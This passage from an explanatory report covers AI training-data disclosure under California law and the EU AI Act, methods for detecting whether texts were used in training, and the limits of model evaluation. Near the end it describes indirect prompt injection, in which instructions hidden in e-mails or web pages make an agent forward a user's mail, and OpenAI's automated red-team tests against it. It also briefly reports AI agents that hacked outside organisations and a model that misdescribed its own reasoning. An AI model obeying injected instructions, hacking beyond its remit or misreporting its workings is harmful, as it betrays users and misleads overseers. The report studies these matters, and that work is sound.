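xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. California maintained that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", in the words of its brief, which MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes. Its lawyers also said that xAI still hadn't identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. By 28 November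 the court had not published a decision, according to Popular AI. The law stays in force in the meantime, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

The lawsuit gives California a reason to say its law requires little. If the attorney general accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, Sokhansanj writes, xAI will struggle to show that complying would expose a secret. But the state would then find it hard to argue that the same summaries are inadequate. Requiring companies to name individual datasets would make the summaries more useful, but it would also strengthen xAI's case.

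Sokhansanj warns that xAI's speech argument, if it succeeds, would also call into question SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and ordinary disclosure rules in finance, health and the environment. Hattingh thinks the AI safety laws would better withstand a trade secret challenge, because they address far greater dangers and let companies withhold trade secrets.

### Reasons and records

Some critics think even a much more detailed list would leave out what matters. Orr argues that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why a company put it there. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run web crawlers, for example, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawlers has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. A list of the collected pages would show this imbalance but not which decision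 caused it, so outsiders wouldn't know what to ask the company to change.

Orr adds that people build datasets through improvised decisions and later describe the process as orderly. This is a real problem, but it also counts against asking companies for their reasons, because a company can invent a respectable motive afterward and an outsider can hardly disprove it. Disclosing the rules a crawler follows would be more useful, because an inspector could compare them with the crawler's code and logs.

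Other critics think a complete list is impossible. In February 2025, Assembly Member Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the committee that softened AB 2013, introduced *Assembly Bill No. 412* (California Legislature, 2025), a proposal about copyrighted material in training data. Opponents correctly object that no record covers every copyrighted work. Copyright doesn't depend on registration, so any blog post or holiday photograph can have an owner who isn't listed in any register, and a company can't look up the owner of each item in a dataset of trillions of tokens.

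But a company doesn't need such a register to tell a particular author whether her work is in its training data, because she can supply the text and the company can search for it. OpenAI opposes that kind of duty too. In December 2025 its copyright policy counsel told a legislative panel that California shouldn't make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, and pointed to the company's deals with news organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). The better practical objection is that a company may struggle to do the search, since Shen and colleagues list fast lookup in very large datasets among the problems that still need research, and a company can only search data it has kept.

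## The EU template for summaries of training content

The European Union gives every company the same form for summarizing its training data, whereas California lets each company write the summary in its own way. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, on the European market. They must publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" using a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The requirement also applies to developers of free, open-source models.

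The European Commission published the template on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. According to the AI Act's preamble, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights while protecting trade secrets, so it should be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed".

The duty applies in stages:

- Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to publish the summary by the day a new model goes on the European market.
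- Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duty.
- By 2 August 2027, developers must also publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. If they can't recover some of the information without disproportionate effort, they have to identify and justify the gap.

### What the form asks for

The first part covers the developer, the model and the data as a whole, including its languages and the date of the newest material. The developer reports the data's size by ticking one of three ranges, which for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024 fall in the top range, as would a dataset ten times larger. Maynard finds in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the ranges often group very different models together. The advocacy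 group Open Future had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, and it complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office settled for broad ranges.

The second part divides the data into six kinds:

| Kind of data | What the developer has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets that anyone can download for free | The name of each large dataset and a link to it; a general description of the others |
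| Private datasets from other parties | For data licensed from rights holders, only that it exists and whether it is text, images, audio or video; for the rest, names if they are publicly known, otherwise a description |
| Material scraped from the web by the developer or on its behalf | The crawler's name and behaviour, the period of collection, the types of website, and the names of the most-scraped websites |
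| User data | Whether it comes from conversations with the model or from the developer's other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | The names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market; information about any others |
| Everything else | A description, for example of books the developer scanned or examples it paid people to write |

A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images.

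The third part covers data processing. EU copyright law lets rights holders opt out of having their works mined for data, and the developer has to describe how it respected those opt-outs. It also has to describe how it kept illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images, out of the training data.

The form requires the least detail about licensed data because, according to the Commission, the rights holders are parties to the contract. But if a publisher signs on behalf of its authors, the authors may not know about the deal, and they won't learn about it from the completed form.

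### The rule on websites

The most demanding field is the list of websites. The developer ranks all the domain names it scraped by how much content it took from each, then lists the top 10%. A company that scraped two million domains would list 200,000, which it can do in a separate file. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. The scope of the rule caused confusion from the start, according to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

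The rule leaves out a lot of the web. It covers only pages that the developer collected or had someone collect for it. A developer that gets pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, has to name the archive but not the websites in it, because the archive counts as a public dataset. In the example above, 1.8 million websites would also remain unlisted, probably including most writers' personal sites.

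For websites that the summary doesn't list, the Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used protected material from a particular domain. This comes close to letting rights holders check whether a specific work was in the training data, but it is voluntary and applies to websites rather than individual works. A novelist could ask about the stories on her own site, but the recommendation doesn't clearly cover a pirated copy of her book elsewhere.

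### The first five documents

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, made the first systematic check of these summaries. They turned the form into 242 metrics, or narrow questions, such as whether the developer gives contact details. An answer scores 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or inadequate. They then multiply the score by a weight for the question's importance, which is 20 for questions about large public datasets and 1 for questions about the document's date.

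The researchers combine the results into two percentages. "Transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether people can find and understand it. The calculation excludes questions that don't apply but includes optional fields, so a developer that gives only the legal minimum loses points.

By January 2026 they had found four summaries and one document that resembled a summary:

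| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, an open collaboration | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The Swiss AI Initiative followed the template closely for Apertus, filling in every field and stating where a section did not apply. The summary lost a few points for including irrelevant material, but Blankvoort and colleagues recommend it as a model for other developers. The public consortium behind Apertus also went beyond the template to full disclosure, releasing the training data and code as well as the weights.

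Microsoft's document for Phi-4 left out whole sections. To the question of whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't answer the question. But Microsoft titled the document "Data Summary" and did not present it as the summary the law requires. Because it released Phi-4 in December 2024, it has until August 2027 to publish that summary. The low score is therefore evidence that the document is poor, but not that Microsoft broke the law.

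High scores also call for caution. Bria trained its model only on licensed data, and the form requires very little detail about such data, so Bria's summary could earn an A for usefulness even if a photographer couldn't learn from it whose pictures the company had used. Apertus and SmolLM3 scored 100% for transparency on scraped data, but most of the questions in that section didn't apply to them, presumably because they reported no scraping of their own. The best summaries therefore hardly tested the scraped-data section, which large companies would find hardest.

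The scoring was also less independent than in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. One researcher scored each document, a second checked the scores with the first, and they recorded no disagreements.

### What the largest companies published

Blankvoort and colleagues first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI. In January 2026 they found none, although some of these companies had released new models since the duty began. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI and Google instead put very brief passages about training data in their model cards, and Mistral put a section in its technical documentation. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required, although small organisations with far fewer lawyers had already completed the form.

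The companies published their summaries once enforcement was close. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so that summary was more than seven months late. Anthropic was more prompt with Claude Opus 5. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) is dated 23 July, the day the company released the model.

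All six companies have now published at least one summary. The AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, keeps a running list called *GPAI Training Transparency*. By 2 December 2026 the group had found 80 summaries and graded 64. Every graded summary from the six companies received a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. Apertus received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness.

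The group also lists 46 models that, on its preliminary analysis, need a summary but don't seem to have one. Google accounts for 14 of them. Four are versions of IBM's Granite, although IBM had by far the highest score in the 2025 transparency index. A few of the 46 may not need their own summary. For example, OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might not need its own if one model is a variant of the other.

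Some summaries on the group's list were hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes reaching OpenAI's summary through a general help page about the AI Act, separate from the company's model documentation. The law doesn't provide for a central website, and Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office create one.

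### How OpenAI filled in the form

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra shows how much difference the template makes. OpenAI devotes seven pages to one model, far more than its California filing gives to all its systems together, and some answers are specific. It discloses that the training data includes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It also names three of its earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, that generated synthetic data for Astra.

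Other answers avoid the question:

- **Websites.** The form asks for domain names and gives "example.com" as a sample. OpenAI lists categories, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals".
- **Licensed data.** The template offers only "Yes" and "No" for whether the company has licensing agreements. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", ticked it, and wrote about broad partnerships that "may include" access to private archives.
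- **Common Crawl.** OpenAI names the archive but not the snapshots it used. With that information, a website's owner could look up which of her pages those snapshots contain, though OpenAI might have filtered them out before training.
- **Newest data.** OpenAI says it collected "some data" no later than 6 August 2026, which doesn't rule out that it collected other data later.

In its answers on user data, OpenAI ticked "No" for data from interactions with the model and "Yes" for data from its other products, which it says include ChatGPT. A reader who saw only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on people's chats.

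In the form, OpenAI also says its crawled data dates from about March 2013 to May 2026, but the company has existed only since December 2015, and it said under California's law that it began collecting data in about 2018. There may be an innocent explanation, such as OpenAI getting the older pages from someone else. Readers can ask about the discrepancy only because both laws required the company to give dates.

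OpenAI's answer to the question about websites is typical. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the specific sites it crawled. This matters to companies like Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Anthropic's summaries don't disclose which domains it scraped. Mistral didn't even name its crawler, which website owners need to know in order to block it.

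The Commission considered the need to protect trade secrets when it designed the template, and decided that companies should disclose the domains they scraped most. Companies have security and commercial reasons for withholding these names, and they can challenge the requirement, as xAI did with a disclosure law in California. But listing categories instead of names doesn't comply with the EU rule.

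### What the AI Office has done

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine. The maximum fine for breaking the rules themselves is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore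 be fined up to €600 million, compared with California's likely penalty of $2,500 per violation.

In early December, the AI Accountability Lab still described the AI Office's inquiry into the summaries as under way. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered a separate case about AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations.

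The prospect of enforcement has already had some effect. In August the AI Accountability Lab found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December its list also included DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. But most of the new summaries are mediocre, so the AI Office's harder task is to get companies to improve what they have published.

### What a fixed form can and can't do

A form makes omissions obvious, whereas in free text a company chooses what to write about and readers may not notice what it has left out. For example, the AI Accountability Lab noticed that xAI's summary for Grok mentions no measures against child sexual abuse material in the section on illegal content. A form also makes companies easier to compare, as the transparency index does. A regulator can easily establish that a list of domain names is missing, since it doesn't need to see any training data or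 decide how much detail is "sufficient".

The EU form has these advantages only where its questions are narrow. Many fields ask for a "general description", and companies answer with the same phrases they use in California. Blankvoort and colleagues found that these narrative fields made the summaries hard to score consistently, and they recommend more structured questions. The law limits how structured the Commission can make the form, because the preamble says developers should be able to provide the summary "in narrative form".

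Even a complete and precise form may be untrue. Blankvoort and colleagues assessed the documents but not the data behind them. One of their most heavily weighted questions is whether the developer left out any large public dataset, but readers can't tell from a document alone. Apertus is an exception because outsiders can inspect its data. Shen and colleagues explain that, for a closed model, it is very hard to confirm that a list is complete without knowing which missing data to test for.

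The AI Office can demand information and evaluate models, but when it supervises the summaries under the AI Act, it does not check whether a developer used particular works. If a company filled in every field but omitted a collection of pirated novels, the form could pass the office's ordinary review. A lawsuit or an employee would be more likely to reveal the omission, and the AI Office now has a tool that whistleblowers can use to report to it.

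## Testing from outside whether a text was in the training data

An author who can't find out from a developer whether her book is in a model's training data can still examine the model itself. Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) gave an early definition of the task as deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data by querying the model. They were concerned about privacy. One of their datasets came from hospital discharges, so learning that someone is in the data reveals that they were a patient. Authors and publishers now hope to use the same methods to provide evidence that a company copied their work.

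### How membership inference works

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A tester can exploit this as follows:

1. She gives the model a finished text and records the probability it assigned to each token, given the tokens before it.
2. She combines these probabilities into a score.
3. She compares the score with a threshold. If the text scores as unusually probable, she flags it as likely training data.

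The simplest score is the loss, which is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities:

loss(x) = −(1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁ … x_N₋₁)]

Here N is the number of tokens in text x, and each term is the probability of a token given everything before it. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a very low loss suggests that the developer trained on the text. But a list of the months also has a low loss, whether or not that list was in the data.

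Refinements are meant to separate texts the model was trained on from texts that are merely easy to predict. One of them, Min-K%, averages the log probabilities of only the least probable tokens, typically the lowest 20%. It is based on the assumption that a text from outside the training data will contain a few tokens with very low probabilities (Kwak and Kim, 2026, *Gap-K%*).

In an invented example, a sentence has ten tokens. Eight are ordinary and get a log probability of −1 (about 37%) whether or not the sentence was in the training data. The other two, a rare surname and an odd verb, get −6 each (0.25%) if the sentence is new to the model and −3 each (5%) if it was in the training data. The average loss over all ten tokens is 2.0 if the sentence is new and 1.4 if it isn't. Min-K% averages only the two hard tokens and gives −6 and −3, a much wider gap.

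A later version, Min-K%++, also accounts for how the model spread its probability over the alternatives to each token. Kwak and Kim's method, Gap-K%, measures how far each token's probability falls below that of the model's top prediction and averages this gap over neighbouring tokens.

All these scores require the model's token probabilities, which a chatbot's users may not be able to see. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) tested three methods that don't need them and instead measure how stable a model's output is. Except on computer code, these methods did little better than guessing. The paper's own method, which doesn't need the probabilities either, did about as well as methods that use them.

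### Why early successes misled

To choose a threshold, the tester has to know how the model scores texts that were not in its training data. Researchers often used texts written after the model's training ended, since the training data could not have included them. The benchmark WikiMIA, for example, sorts Wikipedia articles about events by date.

But newer texts also differ from older ones in ways unrelated to training. An article about a referendum in February 2023 contains a date and names to which a model from 2022 would assign low probability, even if it had never been trained on Wikipedia. A test can therefore succeed on WikiMIA by distinguishing new articles from old ones.

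In Kwak and Kim's tests, Gap-K% performed much worse when the training texts and the other texts were more alike. They used an open model, Pythia-12B, and set thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of the texts from outside the training data. Gap-K% caught 22–25% of the training texts on WikiMIA, but only 7% on Wikipedia passages from a benchmark designed to minimise differences between the two groups. Random guessing at the same false-positive rate would catch 5%.

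A difference in subject can mislead in the same way. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) applied a loss-based test to maths problems and general questions, none of which had been in the model's training data. The test still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.949. AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

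Small experiments also overstate how well these tests work. In the same study, one test's AUC was 0.92 on a model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples but 0.52 on a model fine-tuned on a million, because each example affects the model less when there are more of them.

### What the strongest tests achieve

A fair evaluation of such a test requires texts known to be in the training data and texts from the same source known not to be. Two recent studies met this requirement by training their own models.

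Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, studied pre-training. They wanted to know whether earlier tests failed because they were crude or because the task is inherently hard, so they used one of the strongest known methods, the likelihood ratio attack. The tester trains many "reference models" like the target, about half of them with the text in question and half without it. She then asks which group's losses the target model's loss resembles more:

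score(x) = p_in(loss of the target on x) / p_out(loss of the target on x)

In this formula, p_in describes the losses of the reference models trained with the text, and p_out describes the losses of those trained without it. A score of 10 means the target model's loss is ten times as likely if the text was in its training data as if it was not. Comparing the two groups corrects for texts that are easy to predict, such as a list of months, which have a low loss in both.

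The researchers trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters and used 128 reference models for most of their tests. When they trained on each text once, with a standard amount of data for the model's size, the AUC stayed between 0.547 and 0.699. When they trained one model on the same data ten times, it reached 0.797. The method does better than chance, but an outsider couldn't use it on a commercial model because it would require training dozens of similar models.

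For *WildTrace*, researchers post-trained the open model Olmo 3 in three stages, using over 2.5 million examples, and held some examples back for comparison. Of the 13 methods in their main comparison, Min-K%++ did best, with an average AUC of 0.558.

The table shows how many training texts the tests caught when they wrongly flagged 5% of the others.

| Study | Test | Texts | Training texts caught |
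|---|---|---|---|
| Kwak and Kim | Gap-K% | Wikipedia, older articles against newer ones | 22–25% |
| Kwak and Kim | Gap-K% | Wikipedia, matched passages | 7% |
| Kwak and Kim | Gap-K% | Computer code from GitHub | 35% |
| *WildTrace* | Min-K%++ | Example answers for the model to imitate | 25% |
| *WildTrace* | Min-K%++ | Pairs of better and worse answers | 6% |
| *WildTrace* | Min-K%++ | Tasks on which the model earned rewards | 6% |

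Example answers are easier to detect because training directly raises their probability. In the other two stages, training compares answers or rewards what the model writes, which leaves a weaker trace. Averaged over all three stages, Min-K%++ detected 12% of the training texts. Comparing the target model with its version from before each stage improved detection, but the best average AUC was only 0.604.

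These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were easier to test when the amount of training data stayed the same, but developers usually train larger models on more data. *WildTrace* also tested methods on the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, the Swiss model with public training data, and none did much better than guessing.

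### Why most flags could be wrong

Even a test much better than the *WildTrace* average can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose a publisher checks a million documents, and a developer used 1% of them. The test catches 30% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Used by the developer | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Not used | 990,000 | 49,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 52,500 |

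Only 3,000 of the 52,500 flags, or about 6%, are right. If the developer had used half of the documents, 86% of the flags would be right. The chance that a flag is right therefore depends on how likely it was before the test that the developer had used the text, which the publisher doesn't know.

A stricter threshold reduces false flags, but the remaining flags may still be unreliable. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 texts that their method most confidently identified as training data, and 713 of them were. Half of all the texts in the experiment were training texts. If only 1% had been, about 2% of the texts flagged by a test with the same error rates would have been training texts.

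The publisher also can't be sure that the false positive rate is 5%. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that no outsider can establish this rate for a commercial model. The publisher would need to know how the model would have scored this document if the developer had left it out, and finding out would require retraining the model without it, probably many times.

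Testing on other documents can't replace that experiment. Suppose that, through accidents of training, half of all models trained without a certain novel would still give it a suspiciously low loss, but would never do so for the tester's comparison novels. She would measure a false positive rate of zero, although the true rate for that novel is 50%.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often wrongly flag data that closely resembles training examples. An accused company could demonstrate this in court and argue that its data contained only something similar. Even if a flag isn't proof, it could help a regulator with the power to demand records decide which ones to request.

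### Getting a model to reproduce a text

Extraction provides stronger evidence. The tester gives the model the beginning of a text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. A long, unusual match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues mention common rules of thumb that the output should run to about 50 tokens and be hard to predict, and that the prompt should be short or random-looking so that the model can't copy the answer from it. Plaintiffs in some lawsuits, including the *New York Times* case against OpenAI, have relied on extracted text.

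A summary is much weaker evidence than an extracted passage. Some authors sued OpenAI partly because ChatGPT could summarise their books, but a model could learn the plot of a novel from its Wikipedia page.

Failing to extract a text from a model doesn't prove that the text was absent from the training data, so a developer can't rule out having used a book by showing that its model doesn't reproduce it. As Shen and colleagues point out, a model can memorise a text without reproducing it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract 713 texts that their method had correctly identified as training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and measured the probability of the next 50. None was realistically extractable. Even for the easiest, a tester would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

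### Passages that models complete after their removal

Successful extraction seems to settle the matter, since the model must have got the words from somewhere. But they need not have come from the text in question. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters:

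1. They trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the passages in which it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 passages.
3. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what remained and repeated the test.

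The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. The researchers then filtered more strictly, deleting any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, and about 1% of the completions remained.

For every surviving passage that they looked up, the researchers found near-copies that the filter had left in the data. Under the strictest filter, the surviving passages were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had composed a passage creatively. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with another model and found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in numerous slightly different copies.

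So a long, distinctive extract is still good evidence that the training data contained those words or something very close to them. It doesn't show whose copy the developer used, since the words may have come from a review that quoted them.

The experiment also shows that "in the training data" has no obvious meaning. Researchers commonly say that a text is in a dataset if the two share at least one run of *n* consecutive tokens. OpenAI looked for matches of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4's data for test questions, and Meta used eight tokens for Llama 3. If *n* is very small, almost every novel counts as in the data because it shares a phrase like "at the end of the day". If *n* is 50, a copy of a novel with every fiftieth token changed no longer counts as a match.

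Liu and colleagues showed that a developer could exploit this deliberately. They took short texts too recent to be in the models' training data, including an excerpt from a *New York Times* article, and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. In some they replaced many tokens with random ones, and in others they randomly changed the case of letters. They then fine-tuned existing models on these versions. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, learned to complete one of the original texts word for word from copies in which about half the tokens were random.

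A developer's answer therefore has to include the matching rule to be specific. "Your novel is not in our data" leaves open what counts as a match. A single document could disprove the claim "No document we trained on shares 30 consecutive tokens with your novel." Even this rule would miss the garbled copies, and Liu and colleagues recommend that developers report other measures besides overlap. They think the deeper problem is that any comparison of finished texts ignores how the developer made its data. The garbled copies carry information about the article because someone needed the article to make them.

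### Pooling many weak tests

A publisher with thousands of articles can test whether the developer used the collection as a whole, which is easier than testing for a single article. This is called dataset inference. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a method in which the tester scores many texts from the suspect collection and many comparable texts that the developer can't have used. The tester then applies a t-test, a standard statistical check of whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

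A test that is nearly useless for one article can be convincing when applied to a thousand. Suppose that being in the training data raises a text's score by 0.2 standard deviations. With *n* texts in each group, the test statistic is about 0.2 × √(n/2). For 20 texts it is 0.6, which is indistinguishable from chance. For 1,000 texts it is 4.5, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about four times in a million.

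Pooling also magnifies every other difference between the groups. If the comparison articles are slightly more formal and this changes their scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the evidence against an innocent developer will look just as strong. A good comparison set is hard to find because publishers seldom hold back a random part of their work, and a dishonest owner could choose a misleading set. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found measurable differences even between randomly divided blog posts by a single author. It proposes generating the comparison texts with a language model, but the owner would then have to persuade a court that machine-written imitations are a fair comparison.

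Unpublished drafts have a subtler flaw as comparison texts, because they cannot correct for how publishing a book changes the rest of the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list and could just as well have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every excerpt from the Harry Potter books before training, its model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the Leo Osborne version, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter.

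Some methods come with formal guarantees. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a way to identify training texts among a set of suspect texts while limiting the share of false identifications. But the guarantee assumes that the comparison texts come from the same distribution as the suspect texts that the developer didn't train on, and an outsider has no sure way to check this.

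Pooling can also work without access to probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's completions before and after fine-tuning, and tests whether the change is larger for the suspect texts than for texts the model can't have been trained on. The developer must let customers fine-tune its models, and the comparison texts must again match the suspect texts.

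### Marks planted in advance

An owner can avoid the search for comparison texts by planting a random string, called a canary, in a text before publishing it. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to the hidden code of an article. Later, the newspaper measures the probability a model assigns to this number and to 999 others drawn in the same way.

If the developer never trained on the article, nothing distinguishes the real number from the other 999, so it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. In general, if the owner draws the canary at random from M possibilities and accuses the developer only when it ranks among the top k, then

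false positive rate ≤ k / M

Zhang, Das and colleagues prove this without retraining the model or knowing the developer's data. The proof depends on the owner having chosen the number at random and on the number not having influenced anything else on the web. A meaningless string that only crawlers are likely to read should meet the second condition. To convince others that the first is met, the newspaper could deposit the number with a notary before publishing the article.

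The formula limits false accusations, but it doesn't measure how often a canary reveals that a developer did use the article. The model may not memorise a number that occurs only once. If the newspaper repeats the number on many pages, the developer's filters may recognise the pattern and delete it. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) adds that post-training can weaken a model's memory of such marks.

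The paper instead proposes planting invented facts in ordinary prose and testing later whether the model has learned them. It found that these facts survive filtering better. However, a newspaper can hardly publish invented facts. If readers repeated them elsewhere, a model could also learn them without the developer having used the original page.

*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) uses several kinds of canary, including phrases and patterns in code. It compares the model's probabilities for the canaries with those for matched control queries, and sets the threshold according to how many false accusations the owner will tolerate.

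A data watermark spreads the mark through the whole text. As *Leave No TRACE* (2025) explains, a secret key slightly favours some words over others at each point while a language model is writing, and the result still reads naturally. Someone with the key can then count the favoured words. In a simple version of the scheme, about half the words in unwatermarked text would be favoured by chance. If 560 of 1,000 words in a suspect model's output were favoured, the probability of getting at least that many by chance would be below 1 in 10,000, assuming the words are independent. Zhang, Das and colleagues report that this kind of test can succeed even if only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

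But the watermark comes from the way a language model chooses words, so a novelist could add it only by letting a model rewrite her prose. Few novelists would agree to that, though it may be acceptable for product descriptions. Marks of any kind also don't help with text that developers have already copied.

Owners need stricter thresholds when many of them use marks. If 5,000 publishers each accept a 1% risk of a false accusation and all test the same innocent developer, about 50 will accuse it. A nine-digit canary has a billion possible values, so a publisher can lower that risk to one in a million. The real number then has to rank first among a million candidates, which requires the model to have memorised it very well.

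## Model evaluations and what a willing developer still cannot state

A developer can search its training data for a particular novel, but it can't look up what its finished model will do, so it has to test the model. Most of a modern system card consists of test results. But a test shows only how one version of the model behaved on the requests the testers chose.

### Why the weights don't reveal what a model will do

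Each unit in a model's network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. A weight of 0.37 means nothing on its own, because its effect depends on billions of other weights and on the text the model is reading. OpenAI disclosed in 2020 that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, yet users had to find out by trial and error what it could do. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) recount in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* how writing good prompts became an engineering skill.

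Anyone who has the weights can run the model, which is much more useful than reading the weights. But nobody, including the developer, can run it on every possible input. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens, and some current models accept about a million tokens.

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal activity. They can find patterns of activity that correspond to particular ideas, then check the match by changing the pattern. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

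Researchers can also trace parts of a single calculation. In 2025 an Anthropic team studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply instead described the school method of carrying the one. The tracing took hours of human work even for short prompts and captured only a fraction of the computation.

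Experiments like these are good evidence that a mechanism exists, especially when changing the mechanism also changes the behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence that a behaviour is absent. If a pattern that is active when a model lies stays inactive in a thousand conversations, the model may still have other ways of lying that involve other patterns, or it may lie only in response to a kind of prompt nobody tried. Interpretability therefore supplements behavioural testing but can't yet replace it. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives about four of its more than 200 pages to analyses of the model's internals, in a chapter on how far to trust Anthropic's other alignment tests.

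### One claim about GPT-6 Astra, from test to conclusion

In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model its most robust yet against prompt injection. In the "indirect" form of this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, an e-mail or other material that an AI agent will read. An agent asked to summarise a user's e-mails might then forward them to a stranger.

OpenAI tested this with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. GPT-Red tries to divert the model from the user's request, and OpenAI counts how often the model resists. Astra's success rate was 99.79%, up from 96.23%. OpenAI had introduced these tests in its card for GPT-5.6, and in the Astra card it describes them only briefly. An outsider who wanted to repeat the test from that description would have to guess a lot:

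| What the outsider needs | What OpenAI's description gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
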